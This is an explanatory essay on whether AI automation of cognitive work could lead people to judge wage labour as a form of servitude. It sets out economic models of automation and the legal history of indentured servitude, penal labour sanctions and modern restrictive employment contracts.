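# Automation of cognitive work and the future of employment: will wage labour come to look like indentured servitude?

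## The claim and the words it uses

Most people today live by wage labour, meaning that they work under an employer's direction for pay, mostly because they need the pay to live. Supermarket cashiers and salaried accountants both do wage labour. Some investors, economists and philosophers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over so much of the world's work that nobody will have to sell their labour to eat. A few of them also think that people who can live well without a job will look back on the jobs of the early twenty-first century as a form of servitude.

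Taken strictly, the comparison is with indentured servitude, a contract to work for one master for a fixed number of years, usually to repay a sea passage. A young labourer who could not afford the fare from England to Virginia, for example, might agree to work for several years in exchange for it. Any defence of the comparison has to address the fact that the servant could not lawfully quit, while an accountant today can resign.

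### Who makes the claim

Its most prominent advocate is Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who now runs the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. In the September 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, Khosla asked whether anyone finds it fulfilling to spend thirty years mounting a single type of wheel onto cars, and called such jobs, along with farm work in extreme heat, "a form of servitude, not human flourishing" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Khosla also wrote more broadly of "the servitude of these assignments we call jobs", and more harshly of freeing people from "the slavery of the bottom 50% of really undesirable jobs", which also appears in Khosla's own summary of the essay.

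In June 2026 Khosla went further in a Financial Times article, which Kritik Bakis republished as *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026): "The majority of today's jobs are servitude to survival". A majority of jobs must include a good deal of office work, teaching and nursing, but the article, which is mainly about tax, offers no separate argument for extending the claim beyond the assembly line.

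Khosla's use of the word combines two complaints. One is that many jobs are dull or punishing, like that of the essay's investment banker, who spends sixteen hours a day on a spreadsheet. The other is that people take jobs to survive. A job can fit one complaint without the other, since somebody may happily choose repetitive work, and somebody else may hold a fascinating post only because the rent is due. A legal bar on leaving set indentured servants apart, and neither complaint quite describes that. The narrower comparison with indenture has no clear originator and is harder to defend than anything Khosla wrote.

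Khosla told Fortune that "the need to work will go away" but that people would still work at whatever they wanted to, so he is not against work itself (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts...*). The Financial Times article's forecast for 2035 has 50 million Americans running their own tiny businesses, with AI handling the accounts.

Khosla stands to profit if AI does most jobs, as he predicts. His firm invested $50 million in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2019, at a valuation of $1 billion; by early 2026 the valuation was $780 billion, according to Shontell (2026), in *Famed investor Vinod Khosla predicts free AI labor...*. His financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence about the forecast, but hardly a reason to think him insincere. He traces the idea that people will have to redefine what it means to be human to an interview he gave in 2000, before OpenAI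 existed.

Others in the industry make the same economic forecast without mentioning servitude. Elon Musk, who has a large stake in AI, told The Economist that money will be irrelevant by 2036 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects similar statements from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman wrote that the price of labour "will fall toward zero". Amodei expects people to stay useful in the short term by concentrating on what they do relatively well, but thinks that in the long run AI will be too capable and too cheap for this to save their jobs. Rogelberg notes that many economists and executives outside the technology industry are more sceptical.

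### Three things the claim can mean

The claim that people will see today's jobs as servitude may be a forecast about how people will feel, a complaint about the present, or a moral principle about the future. Evidence for one of these readings can be irrelevant to another.

As a forecast, the sentence is only about how later generations will feel. Attitudes to work have changed before. Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, observes that before industrialisation people had very little sense that work itself could be dignified or meaningful, and drew their identity from a dense social world instead. The investor Albert Wenger (2026) writes in *Philosophy Mondays* that industrial societies then told stories that celebrated work and disparaged leisure, until "what do you do?" became a question about someone's job. If esteem for jobs grew with factories and offices, it could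 also fade as they decline.

But even if attitudes change, later generations may not feel relieved. Collier fears a world in which personal connections determine everyone's standing, and still has some sympathy for the work ethic. People living in such a world might envy the cashier, who could earn a place without being liked. And even if a forecast of this kind came true, the later generation could be wrong, because people do misjudge their ancestors.

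A second possible meaning is that wage labour is already unjust, whatever machines do. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026) come close to this view in *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education*. They write that most employees have little democratic say over their pay, hours or surveillance, and are normally free to leave only if they "subordinate themselves elsewhere", since the alternative is starvation. "Starvation" is too strong for countries that pay unemployment benefits, and Hillman and Kirchschlaeger grant that unions and labour law have softened some of these conditions. Despite both qualifications, their point about exit holds, because the right to leave any particular employer does not give workers a right to do without employers. Nineteenth-century critics called this "wage slavery".

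That complaint does not depend on AI. If it is wrong for managers to hold such authority over people who cannot afford to leave, it was wrong in 1926 as well, and automation only makes a remedy cheaper. A related complaint concerns meaning rather than power. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, contrasts mainstream economists, who regard work as meaningful and want technology to complement it, with "post-work" writers, who hold that work in a capitalist economy is invariably meaningless and call for full automation. A job can be meaningless without being unfree, so the post-work writers need a further argument to justify the word "servitude".

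The remaining possibility is that compelling people to work becomes unjust once nobody needs the work. A captain may fairly order everyone to the pumps while the ship is leaking, but needs another justification to keep withholding dinner from anyone who stops pumping after the leak is closed. The philosopher Manuel Delaflor reasons along these lines in *There is no post-work society, only a post-survival one*. Delaflor argues that AI is loosening the links between labour, production and survival, so societies should guarantee food, shelter, healthcare and energy to everyone, working or not, and leave jobs to serve ambition and status. In *The Case Against Wage Labor*, the pseudonymous writer vraserx argues that once machines can do what people had to do to survive, "the moral logic of wage dependence starts to collapse".

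Economists have a version of this idea that does not depend on justice. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, imagine a planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing. As machines produce more and human labour adds less, the planner phases out work, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least, because they give up the least by stopping. Welfare systems that push those people into jobs do the reverse, and use up their leisure for little gain.

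The principle about needless compulsion makes it harder to compare today's jobs with servitude. If compulsion is wrong only when the work is unnecessary, it is not wrong now, as long as society needs the work. A later generation that condemned the jobs of the 2020s would be judging them by conditions that did not yet exist. Khosla writes that today's jobs *are* servitude, which fits the view that wage labour is already objectionable, but much of the essay's case depends on work becoming unnecessary.

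### The economic terms

Cognitive work is work people do mainly by thinking, writing, calculating and communicating, such as drafting a contract or reconciling a company's accounts. Most office work is cognitive, and Khosla thinks white-collar jobs might be the first to disappear.

Full automation is a state in which machines *can* do every economically valuable task, whether or not anyone uses them for all of them. If robots could cut hair as well as any barber, and could match people at every other job too, that would be full automation even in a town that stayed loyal to its barbers. Korinek and Juelfs express the idea formally. Let *F*(*ℓ*, *m*) be the output that an economy gets from an amount of labour *ℓ* and a stock of machines *m*. Machines are perfect substitutes for labour if, for every *ℓ* and *m*, there is some additional quantity of machines Δ*m* such that

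*F*(0, *m* + Δ*m*) ≥ *F*(*ℓ*, *m*).

The condition is met if enough extra machines could produce, with nobody working, whatever people and machines now produce together. It does not depend on what the machines cost. If a robot cleaner cost ten times a human cleaner's wage, employers would keep the human. Korinek and Juelfs therefore use a separate term, economic redundancy, for the point at which the machines that replace a worker cost less than the worker's bare subsistence.

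Khosla himself forecasts less than full automation. According to the essay's summary, he expects 80% of the work in 80% of all jobs to be automated within twenty-five years. If jobs contain roughly equal amounts of work, that is 64% of the total (0.8 × 0.8), which leaves more than a third for people. The question of who would do that work, and under what pressure, would remain.

The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work. With an average wage *w*, employment *ℓ* and national income *Y*, it equals *wℓ*/*Y*. Suppose a country has an income of 100 and its workers receive 60, a labour share of 60%. If income rises to 150 and workers' pay to 75, the share falls to 50% although workers are better off. If income rises to 200 while pay falls to 50, the share is 25% and workers have become poorer in a richer country. A fall in the labour share is therefore not enough to determine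 whether workers are better or worse off.

The income that labour does not receive goes to owners as capital income, which they earn by owning things such as shares, land, buildings or computers. Examples are a landlord's rent and the dividend on a share in a chipmaker. A basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no requirement to work or own property. For example, a government might send $1,000 a month to surgeons and unemployed waiters alike.

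### From better machines to a new verdict

To get from automation to the judgement that jobs were servitude, four things have to happen:

1. Machines do most of the work that people now do for pay, and do it cheaply enough for employers to switch.
2. Income reaches people by some route other than wages.
3. People living on that income are freer than they were as employees.
4. People then judge the old arrangement by the new standard, and find it unfree.

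No step guarantees the next. A payment might replace a wage without making the recipient much freer if officials can withdraw it from anyone who annoys them. People who are freer might still remember their old jobs fondly. The most serious doubt is about income. Those who raise it often accept that the machines will arrive, but worry that people who lose their wages without getting another income will be harmed rather than freed.

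In Korinek and Juelfs's model, whether a person works depends on their productivity and their income from other sources. A person whose labour is worth little and who has almost no other income cannot survive. With higher productivity, the same person works, first out of need and then, as other income grows, out of choice. With enough other income, the person stops working. Automation that drives down wages can therefore push someone towards destitution or leisure, depending on their other income. If wages fall far enough, Korinek and Juelfs conclude, avoiding "mass misery" will require some way of distributing income other than the labour market.

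For two centuries automation raised wages, which largely prevented this problem. Barnett (2025) notes that record in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, but argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in all areas, could break the pattern. The record offers little reassurance because the gains reached most households through their pay, which full automation might take away. *Life after work*, by the AI company Mechanize, is more hopeful. It predicts that wages will collapse but people will prosper anyway on investments, rent and government transfers. It also acknowledges that most people now get most of their income by selling their labour. A family with no shares or property would depend on the transfers, and therefore on political decisions.

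Khosla agrees about the politics. Responding to Musk's prediction in July 2026, he wrote that he would "modify" it to say that money will not matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (quoted in Lichtenberg). In his essay he warns of a small elite that thrives while everyone else faces instability, and according to the summary, the good outcome is possible only with something like a basic income. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 treats the existing tax code and safety net as dangerously unprepared. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) calls the outcome if nobody intervenes a "technological aristocracy". The people most excited about automation and the people most worried by it therefore agree on a good deal, and differ mainly over how likely governments are to act.

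Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, sets out a case for pessimism on that point. On what he calls the "thin veneer" view, governments and owners of capital treat workers decently because they need them, and once they no longer do, they have no reason to pay for anything beyond perhaps bare subsistence. Whether the view is correct depends on what else supports the welfare state, such as votes, habit or conscience, but anyone who expects abundance to spread by itself needs to answer it.

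Help may also come too late, even if governments do act in the end. Khosla expects a transition of ten to twenty-five years that "could be very messy". A displaced worker, someone who loses a job because the employer closes or cuts posts, cannot pay this month's rent out of a basic income that a legislature may pass in 2040. Workers still needed a wage when coal mining declined or manufacturing moved abroad, and Wenger notes that these losses often left people and communities in despair.

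## How indentured servitude came to be judged unfree

People have changed their minds about a common labour contract before. For about two centuries Europeans signed indentures to reach America, mostly of their own accord, and few lawyers doubted that a free person could agree to one. American judges now treat forced work under such a contract as involuntary servitude, which the constitution forbids. That reversal took more than a century, and the end of the servant trade contributed less to it than one might expect.

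### How an indenture worked

Indentures allowed migrants to borrow the fare for their passage. According to *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* (Galenson, 1984), passage to Virginia usually cost £6 until the middle of the seventeenth century, while an unskilled English labourer in 1620 could earn £10 to £15 in a full year. Teenage farm servants probably earned less. These migrants had no property to offer as security, and a lender in London could not easily pursue a debtor in Virginia, so they pledged years of work. Colonists occasionally used the same security for other loans. In 1640 a Barbados planter borrowed 2,000 pounds of cotton and agreed that if he failed to repay it, the lender could "take the body of me Richard Atkinson" as a servant for six years.

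A contract from 1773 shows how indenture usually worked. James Best, a labourer, agreed in London to serve a ship's captain, or anyone to whom the captain passed the contract, for three years after landing in Philadelphia. He would go free if he could raise £15 within twenty-one days of arrival. That September David Rittenhouse of Philadelphia paid the £15, and Best owed him the three years of service. Captains usually sold such contracts to the highest bidder, according to the American Philosophical Society's *What is Indentured Servitude?*. Under the redemptioner system, a variant common among Germans, migrants sailed on credit and had a short time after landing to find the money or a master before the captain sold their labour.

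Best's term was short, since most servants in the colonial period served four years or more. Under a 1705 Virginia act, summarised in Salisbury University's *Record #119 from Laws and Legislation Related to Slavery and Free Blacks*, Christian servants who arrived without a written contract served five years if they were over nineteen, and until they were twenty-four if they were younger. Masters provided food, clothing and lodging instead of wages. Servants typically could not marry, trade on their own account or choose where to live. Galenson points out that, unlike ordinary debtors, they could not end the contract at any time by repaying what they still owed.

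The standard penalty for runaway servants in the northern colonies was extra service of twice the time lost, though courts also commonly ordered whipping. Virginia's judges could be much harsher. In 1640 they sentenced Christopher Miller, who had plotted with other servants to escape in a stolen boat with stolen guns, to thirty lashes, a letter R burnt into his cheek and a year in a shackle. After finishing his term with his master, he was to serve the colony for another seven years, according to the court minutes in *Primary Sources*, a collection on servitude in the early colonies.

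Servants who completed their terms received "freedom dues", typically two suits of clothes, one of them new, and sometimes goods, land or money. Some prospered, but the American Philosophical Society estimates that only one in seven became a landowner in the Delaware Valley, and many died before their contracts ended.

Organised markets for European servants ran from about 1620, in Jamestown, to about 1820, in Philadelphia, Baltimore and New Orleans. During the eighteenth century, roughly half of European emigrants to British North America paid for the voyage by contracting to work as servants, as Grubb notes in *The Disappearance of Organized Markets for European Immigrant Servants in the United States* (1994). By 1775, servants under contract made up only 2 or 3% of the colonial workforce. Planters had by then largely turned to enslaved Africans, who had no contract and no date of release.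 They did so first for unskilled work and later for skilled work, as the relative costs of servants and slaves changed (Galenson, 1981).

### Consent at the start, or consent throughout

In England and the early colonies, courts could order hired labourers and craftsmen, as well as indentured servants, to finish an agreed term and could punish those who left. In *Take This Job and Shove It*, a review of the legal historian Robert Steinfeld's book on the subject, Bush (1993) writes that the English saw no conflict between these laws and the personal freedom they took pride in. Over the eighteenth century, the American colonies dropped fines and imprisonment for most hired workers who broke a labour contract. By the 1780s, immigrant servants were the only adult white workers on land who still faced these penalties. In *Freedom of Contract and Freedom of Person*, Steinfeld (2002) calls the reasons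 for this "a bit of a mystery".

In 1787 Congress banned "slavery" and "involuntary servitude" in the Northwest Territory, which included the future states of Indiana and Illinois. Ships were still bringing in white servants, and Steinfeld thinks the drafters probably regarded the servants' contracts as voluntary. The dispute over what these terms meant began with black workers. Settlers from neighbouring slave states brought enslaved people into the territory and kept them in bondage by having them sign indentures for twenty, forty or more years.

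Mary Clark, a black woman in Indiana, had signed a contract to work for twenty years as a servant and housemaid. In 1821 the state's highest court accepted that she had bound herself voluntarily, but freed her anyway. The judges reasoned that the law could presume service was voluntary as long as the servant stayed without complaint. Clark had shown that she was no longer willing by asking a court to release her, so from then on her master was holding her in involuntary servitude.

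The Illinois Supreme Court used a different test in *Phoebe v. Jay* (1828), which concerned a black woman with a forty-year indenture. The judges asked whether the servant had consented when she signed. If she had, holding her to the contract did not turn her work into involuntary servitude, however much she had come to hate it. The judges thought Phoebe had not consented. Under the territorial statute, if a slave refused to sign, the master could send them back to the state they had come from, so the alternative to forty years of service was slavery. Justice Lockwood wrote that it would be "an insult to common sense" to call this a free decision.

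Slavery therefore played a different role in each case. In Illinois, the threat of slavery made the worker's signature worthless. A white migrant who signed in London faced no such threat, so the Illinois test would have left most white servants bound. The Indiana test applied to everyone because it depended only on whether the worker now wanted to leave. But judges reached it in the case of a woman whose indenture closely resembled the slavery that Congress had banned.

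The Indiana rule also limited what people could agree to. A person who may always quit cannot make a binding promise to stay, even in return for something valuable such as passage to America, and Steinfeld places this limit at the centre of the history. Liberals of the period believed in both freedom of contract and freedom of the person, but the two conflicted on this point, and Illinois gave priority to the first while Indiana gave it to the second.

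### The Supreme Court and the right to quit

Most employers and workers in the northern states came to follow the Indiana view in practice, although few judges wrote it into constitutional law. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, repeated the words "involuntary servitude" without defining them. After the Civil War, army officers and some federal agents forced freed people to complete their labour contracts and could still believe they were bringing free labour to the South.

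From the 1880s, Southern legislatures turned to a less direct method, passing "false pretences" laws under which a worker who took an advance on wages and left before working it off could be jailed for fraud. Landowners typically signed black farm workers to one-year contracts and paid them an advance at the start, so the laws made it risky to leave before the harvest.

The Supreme Court first addressed the question directly in *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897). Several merchant seamen had deserted in Oregon, and officers had arrested them and put them back on board against their will. Justice Brown, writing for the majority, took the Illinois side, holding that a servitude someone "knowingly and willingly entered into" could not be involuntary. Otherwise, he argued, a sailor might abandon ship in a storm. He added that the amendment had never been meant to disturb the old exception for seamen.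 Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that servitude becomes involuntary from the moment a person "is compelled against his will to continue", and warned that states could now treat railway workers and domestic servants in the same way. The *San Francisco Examiner* wrote that a deep-water sailor differed from a slave only by $15 per month.

Harlan's view prevailed within eight years. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), Justice Brewer wrote that peonage, or forced work to pay off a debt, was involuntary servitude even if the debtor had agreed to it. A free worker might owe damages for breaking a contract, but "can elect at any time to break it". The court struck down Alabama's false pretences law on the same principle in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), and Florida's in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), after a labourer who had taken a $5 advance was sentenced to a $100 fine, or sixty days in jail if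 he could not pay. Justice Jackson defended the right to quit on practical grounds. He reasoned that workers protect themselves against bad pay and harsh treatment mainly by moving to another employer, and that an employer who can hold on to them has little reason to improve.

Race influenced these rulings too. Steinfeld argues that northern elites readily condemned penal sanctions when southern landowners used them against black workers, but were less certain when the workers were white. Between 1901 and 1907 Minnesota, Michigan and Maine, which had never had plantation slavery, passed their own false pretences laws, aimed at white workers who had accepted fares to remote logging, mining or railway camps. Workers could be jailed for leaving before they had worked off the fare, which made the arrangement close to an indenture. One rural justice in Maine heard fifty or sixty such cases.

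### Jail for quitting in industrial England

English workers did not gain the right to quit until well after the Industrial Revolution. The Master and Servant Act of 1823 let magistrates imprison most kinds of manual worker for up to three months for leaving before their contracts ended, though clerks and managers were exempt. In 1845, as part of a reform intended to free the market, Prussia made factory workers liable to fines or up to fourteen days in prison for the same offence. It dropped these penalties in 1869.

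English employers brought about 10,000 proceedings a year under the law between 1857 and 1875, more than the number of prosecutions for petty theft. Typically an employer complained, a constable arrested the worker, and the magistrate offered a choice between prison and going back to work. Most workers chose to go back. After an 1867 reform, magistrates usually imposed a fine first, but workers who could not pay or refused to return still risked jail.

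Naidu and Yuchtman (2011), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, studied when employers prosecuted workers and how wages changed after Parliament abolished the penal sanctions in 1875. For the first question, they compared prosecutions in 219 districts of England and Wales from 1858 to 1875 with changes in the prices of coal, iron and cotton cloth. When the price of iron rises, ironworks want more labour and rival employers offer better pay, so workers have more reason to leave. A 25% rise in the price of iron went with about 16 extra prosecutions a year in each district of the iron-producing counties, compared with an average of 48 a year across all districts. Prosecutions for vagrancy, which came from the police rather than employers, showed no such pattern. This suggests that employers were using the courts to keep workers they would otherwise have had to pay more.

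For the second question they compared wages in 52 counties from 1851 to 1905. Repeal should have made most difference where employers had prosecuted most, so they estimated an equation of this form:

log(*wage*) = *β* × *after 1875* × log(*prosecutions per head*) + county effect + year effect + other controls.

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as Durham and Devon, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected the whole country. The term *after 1875* is 1 after repeal and 0 before it, so *β* measures how much more wages rose after 1875 in counties with many prosecutions than in counties with few. In the simplest version, *β* was 0.0206. This means wages rose about 1.5% more (0.0206 × 0.72 ≈ 0.015) in a county one standard deviation above the average on the logarithmic scale (0.72, or about twice the typical number of prosecutions) than in an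 average county. With more controls, the figure fell to about 1%, and in some versions that also allowed for the previous year's wage, it was 0.2 to 0.35%.

Wages also became more responsive to demand. Before repeal, a rise in the price of coal had no measurable effect on wages in coal counties, whereas afterwards a 10% rise went with a wage increase of about 1%. Naidu and Yuchtman interpret this as the end of a kind of insurance, in which a worker who could not leave in good years could get a contract that protected him in bad ones, but at a lower average wage. Some workers valued that protection. When coal owners replaced annual contracts with monthly ones in 1844, the miners asked for six-month contracts. Unions still campaigned for repeal, according to Naidu and Yuchtman, because employers could also use the law against strikers, and no individual worker could prevent that by choosing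 a shorter contract.

The wage effect is modest and somewhat uncertain. Counties with many prosecutions differed from others in ways that the controls may have missed. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced all the regression tables in the published version of Naidu and Yuchtman's paper (2013) and then varied the methods. The results held in half of their checks, and the test statistics were on average 74% as large as in the original. The findings weakened when they compared Master and Servant cases with other prosecutions, and when they allowed each region to follow its own path from year to year. Those checks mainly concern the link between labour demand and prosecutions, so the wage claim needs at least as much caution.

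### Cheaper passage or changed minds?

One explanation for the change is that migrants no longer needed indentures, or employers no longer needed servants. The other is that workers resisted and persuaded judges and legislators to see the contract differently. The economic explanation better accounts for the decline of the servant trade, while workers' resistance better explains the change in the law.

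Galenson favours the explanation that indentured servitude declined because more migrants could afford the fare. He assumes that migrants would rather save for the fare if they could, because servants gave up so much freedom. He therefore compares fares with migrants' means. Most of the nineteenth-century fall in fares from Britain to the United States had happened by about 1830, and European incomes had grown. More migrants also travelled as families, who used indentures less. Among Germans arriving in Philadelphia between 1785 and 1804, 51% of single men were indentured, compared with 35% of married adults.

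Grubb (1994), in *The End of European Immigrant Servitude in the United States*, tested the competing explanations on sixty years of data. He concluded that servitude ended because migrants had found better ways to finance the journey, and that chance events determined when it ended. He rejected cheaper fares, legal restrictions and weak demand for servants as causes.

The crisis of 1816–17 may have been one of those events. Thousands of destitute Germans were stranded in Amsterdam on their way to America, and in June 1817 the Dutch began turning back anyone without a contract for the voyage. Recorded departures for America from the state of Württemberg fell from an average of 1,290 a month that spring to 30 in July (Boyd 2019, *The Crisis of 1816/17*). Boyd gives the law a larger role than Grubb does, but the Dutch authorities were trying to keep paupers out of their ports, not judging servitude.

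Boyd also found signs of resistance. In 1819, 385 migrants who had sailed to Philadelphia on credit refused to sign indentures on arrival, which ruined their backers. German Americans told another investor's servants that they were "free as the air". A Tennessee court sided with 22 redemptioners who would not honour their contracts. Fogleman's *The Transformation of Immigration into the United States* traces the cultural setting for this collapse to the American Revolution.

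After Britain abolished slavery, however, planters in the Caribbean revived indenture and recruited workers in Asia, which a general change of conscience cannot explain. Galenson cites an estimate that 775,000 bound Indian and Chinese workers went to the West Indies and South America during the nineteenth century, and the system lasted until 1917. Employers brought the contract back when they needed labour and could find people too poor to pay for their own passage.

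The end of penal sanctions in England is much harder to explain by economics. Employers were still prosecuting thousands of workers a year when Parliament abolished the sanctions. Unions had campaigned against them since the early 1860s, and many urban craftsmen gained the vote in 1867. In the 1874 election candidates of both main parties promised repeal, and the Conservatives passed it in 1875 over the objections of many of their business supporters. At first the unions mainly objected to unequal treatment, since an employer who broke the same contract did not face prison. The comparison with slavery spread more slowly. Steinfeld's example of a judge worrying about turning "contracts of service" into "contracts of slavery" dates from 1890, fifteen years after repeal.

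Workers' resistance explains less in the American South. Federal officials started the peonage cases that reached the Supreme Court, and black farm workers, most of whom could not vote, had no comparable movement. American seamen did organise, but shipowners had stopped using the last criminal penalties for deserting private ships long before Congress abolished them in 1915.

### A choice between evils

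Steinfeld accepts that slavery is normally far more coercive than wage labour, but concludes that the difference is one of degree. Slave owners usually made slaves choose between hard labour and something worse, such as torture or death, rather than moving their limbs by force. A wage worker may have to choose between an unpleasant job and an inadequate welfare payment. In each case, one could say that the worker was forced, or that the worker freely chose the lesser evil.

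Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had made a similar point in his dissent in *Bailey*. He asked why, if the threat of prison makes labour involuntary, the threat of a lawsuit for damages does not, since both exist to make people keep their word. Holmes thought the state should forbid bad contracts and could properly enforce fair ones. The majority treated prison, but not damages, as incompatible with freedom, and never really answered his objection.

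For Steinfeld, the law determines which hard choices some people may impose on others, not where coercion begins. An employer may make people choose between working and losing their wages, but may no longer make them choose between working and going to prison. A government may keep poor relief less attractive than a job, as John Stuart Mill recommended. Philosophers have proposed other ways to distinguish a forced choice from a merely unpleasant one, but Steinfeld's claim is about how judges and legislators drew the line.

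In one respect, Steinfeld makes the line between prison and damages look more arbitrary than it was. Damages mean little to somebody with no property, which is why nineteenth-century employers wanted prison sentences. Both penalties put pressure on workers, but a penniless worker who owed damages could still take another job, whereas one facing a magistrate usually had to return to the same employer. Legislators still had to decide how much that difference mattered, so Steinfeld is right that logic alone did not settle where the line fell.

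### What the precedent can show about wage labour

The history shows that a voluntary contract can later be judged unfree because people have changed the test, without discovering any new facts about the contract. Judges went from asking whether a worker had agreed to asking whether the worker could leave. Somebody who thinks wage labour is unfree wants judges to ask also whether the worker could afford to leave employment altogether. Steinfeld's account leaves room for that, since it treats the amount of economic pressure modern law permits as a legal choice, and the law could in principle permit less.

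But the precedent also counts against comparing wage labour to indenture. Americans came to condemn indenture because servants could not quit, and workers in most jobs today can. The English unions that fought penal sanctions were demanding the freedom to change employers, which Justice Jackson also defended in 1944. Both condemned bound labour by contrasting it with wage labour, so a critic of wage labour has to argue that the right to quit is not enough to make work free.

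The history also does not show that people turn against a form of labour once they can do without it. European migrants largely stopped using indentures before most of the law changed, roughly the order a prediction about automation requires. But English employers lost their penal sanctions while they still found them useful, and Caribbean planters revived indenture after Europeans had given it up. The Supreme Court chose the Illinois test in 1897, three-quarters of a century after Mary Clark went free.

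The remedies also differ, because Parliament could give workers the right to quit by repealing a statute, whereas freeing people from wage labour would require another source of income for them.

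## What compels people to work for wages

An employee who resigns today does not risk prison, but still has to pay the rent. A modern job can therefore resemble an indenture in the financial pressure to keep working, without the legal punishment for quitting.

### An indenture and a job, feature by feature

An eighteenth-century indenture, an ordinary American job and a job with legal ties to the employer compare as follows:

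| Feature | Indenture | Ordinary job | Job with legal ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent at entry | Usually | Yes | Yes, though often to terms the worker had no chance to negotiate |
| Right to quit | None until the term ended | Yes, usually at any time | Yes, but quitting may bring a debt, a ban on similar work or the loss of a visa |
| Sale of the contract | Common | Rare, though a firm's buyer may keep its staff | Rare |
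| Control outside working hours | Extensive, including marriage, trade and lodging | Limited, though employers can dismiss people for much off-duty conduct | Greater if the employer also provides housing |
| Fixed end | Yes, often after four years or more | Usually none | The tie often expires, but the need for a job does not |
| Alternative to accepting | Usually poorly paid work at home | Another job, savings, family support or benefits | The same, or for a migrant, work in the home country |

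The servant looks better off on two of these features. A young labourer in London could refuse an indenture and go on earning wages in England, so the usual alternative to an indenture was wage labour. The servant also knew the date of release, whereas an employee without savings can leave any particular job tomorrow but may need some job for forty years. This second advantage is smaller than it looks, because servants who finished their terms without land also had to look for wage work.

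The sale of indentured servants' contracts may have mattered less than it sounds. American sports teams still trade players' contracts, which can force a basketball player to move across the country. Few people call this servitude, partly because the player earns a great deal and can retire.

The right to quit is the clearest difference between wage labour and indentured servitude, but some modern contracts make it harder to use. A non-compete clause forbids a worker to join or start a rival business for some time after leaving. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission estimated that these clauses bound about 30 million workers, or nearly one in five. It issued a rule banning almost all of them, but a federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. Regulation is therefore mainly left to the states. California voids nearly all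 non-competes, while a 2025 Florida law lets employers enforce them against some well-paid staff for up to four years.

Training-repayment agreements come closer to the original bargain. The employer pays for training, and a worker who leaves before an agreed date owes some or all of the cost. In a 2020 survey by Cornell University, nearly a tenth of American workers said they were under such an agreement. A dog groomer who sued the pet-shop chain PetSmart in 2022 alleged that the company had demanded $5,500 for training and tools because she left within two years. Like the fare to Philadelphia, the training is an advance that the worker pays off by staying. But the groomer could leave and owe the money, and no court could order her back to work. California banned most new agreements of this kind from January 2026.

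Workers whose visas depend on one employer have even more to lose by quitting. The American H-2A programme admits foreign farm workers for seasonal jobs with approved employers, and the Department of Labor certified about 385,000 such jobs in the 2024 fiscal year. These workers may resign, but they then lose permission to work and, before long, to stay in the country. A rule that took effect in January 2025 gave them up to sixty days to find another sponsor. Even so, a worker who borrowed money at home to pay a recruiter may not feel much freer to leave than an indentured servant did.

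None of these ties restores penal sanctions. They are the best modern parallel to indenture, but they cover a minority of jobs. The charge that wage labour in general is a kind of servitude has a long history.

### The history of "wage slavery"

The comparison between wages and servitude began as an insult to workers. The Roman statesman Cicero wrote in *On Duties*, in a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, that for people paid for labour rather than skill, "the very wage is a contract of servitude". He went on to call all craftsmen's trades demeaning, and was especially scornful of fishmongers, butchers and cooks, but he did not criticise employers in the passage.

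Defenders of American slavery compared it to wage labour to excuse themselves. In 1858 Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina told northern senators that their hired manual workers were essentially slaves too, and that southern slaves at least had employment for life. Abolitionists called the analogy spurious. Abraham Lincoln answered that a northern labourer could save up and eventually work for himself. That was a good answer only while labourers could realistically expect to do so, and it became weaker as factories replaced workshops.

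Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote of his first paid work in Massachusetts that he was now his own master. He was less sure by 1883, when he warned in a Louisville speech, printed in *Three Addresses on the Relations Subsisting between the White and Colored People*, of "a slavery of wages only a little less galling and crushing" than chattel slavery. He complained, among other things, that southern landowners paid black workers in orders for a shopkeeper's goods instead of cash, which left the workers at the mercy of both landowner and shopkeeper. His warning is therefore stronger evidence about jobs that tie workers in such ways than about wage labour in general.

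The American labour movement developed the idea most carefully. *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (Gourevitch, 2015) reconstructs the thinking of the Knights of Labor, a workers' organisation founded by a few Philadelphia garment workers in 1869 that had about 700,000 members at its peak in 1886. The Knights admitted women and black workers, but not Chinese workers. They wanted to replace the wage system with cooperatives, firms owned and run by their workers, and they founded roughly 500 that produced goods.

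In 1882 the Knights' newspaper printed a definition of slavery taken without acknowledgement from the seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney. Under this definition, anyone who must obey a master and depend on his will is a slave, even if the master is "the gentlest man in the world". Philosophers now call this condition domination, meaning subjection to another person's power to interfere at will, whether or not that person uses it. Sidney was attacking kings, and he thought a gentleman could direct and dismiss his own servants as he liked, so the Knights were turning his words against people like him.

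Gourevitch finds that the Knights saw domination before, during and after the signing of a labour contract. Workers without land or tools could not produce anything until they found an employer. The employer could usually wait longer for a better offer, because workers needed wages to eat. Once they had signed, workers had to obey orders on everything the contract left open. A union could support members who held out for better terms, but they would still eventually need an employer. Ira Steward, a machinist and campaigner for the eight-hour day, thought workers who were free enough to make a fair labour contract would be "too free to need contracts".

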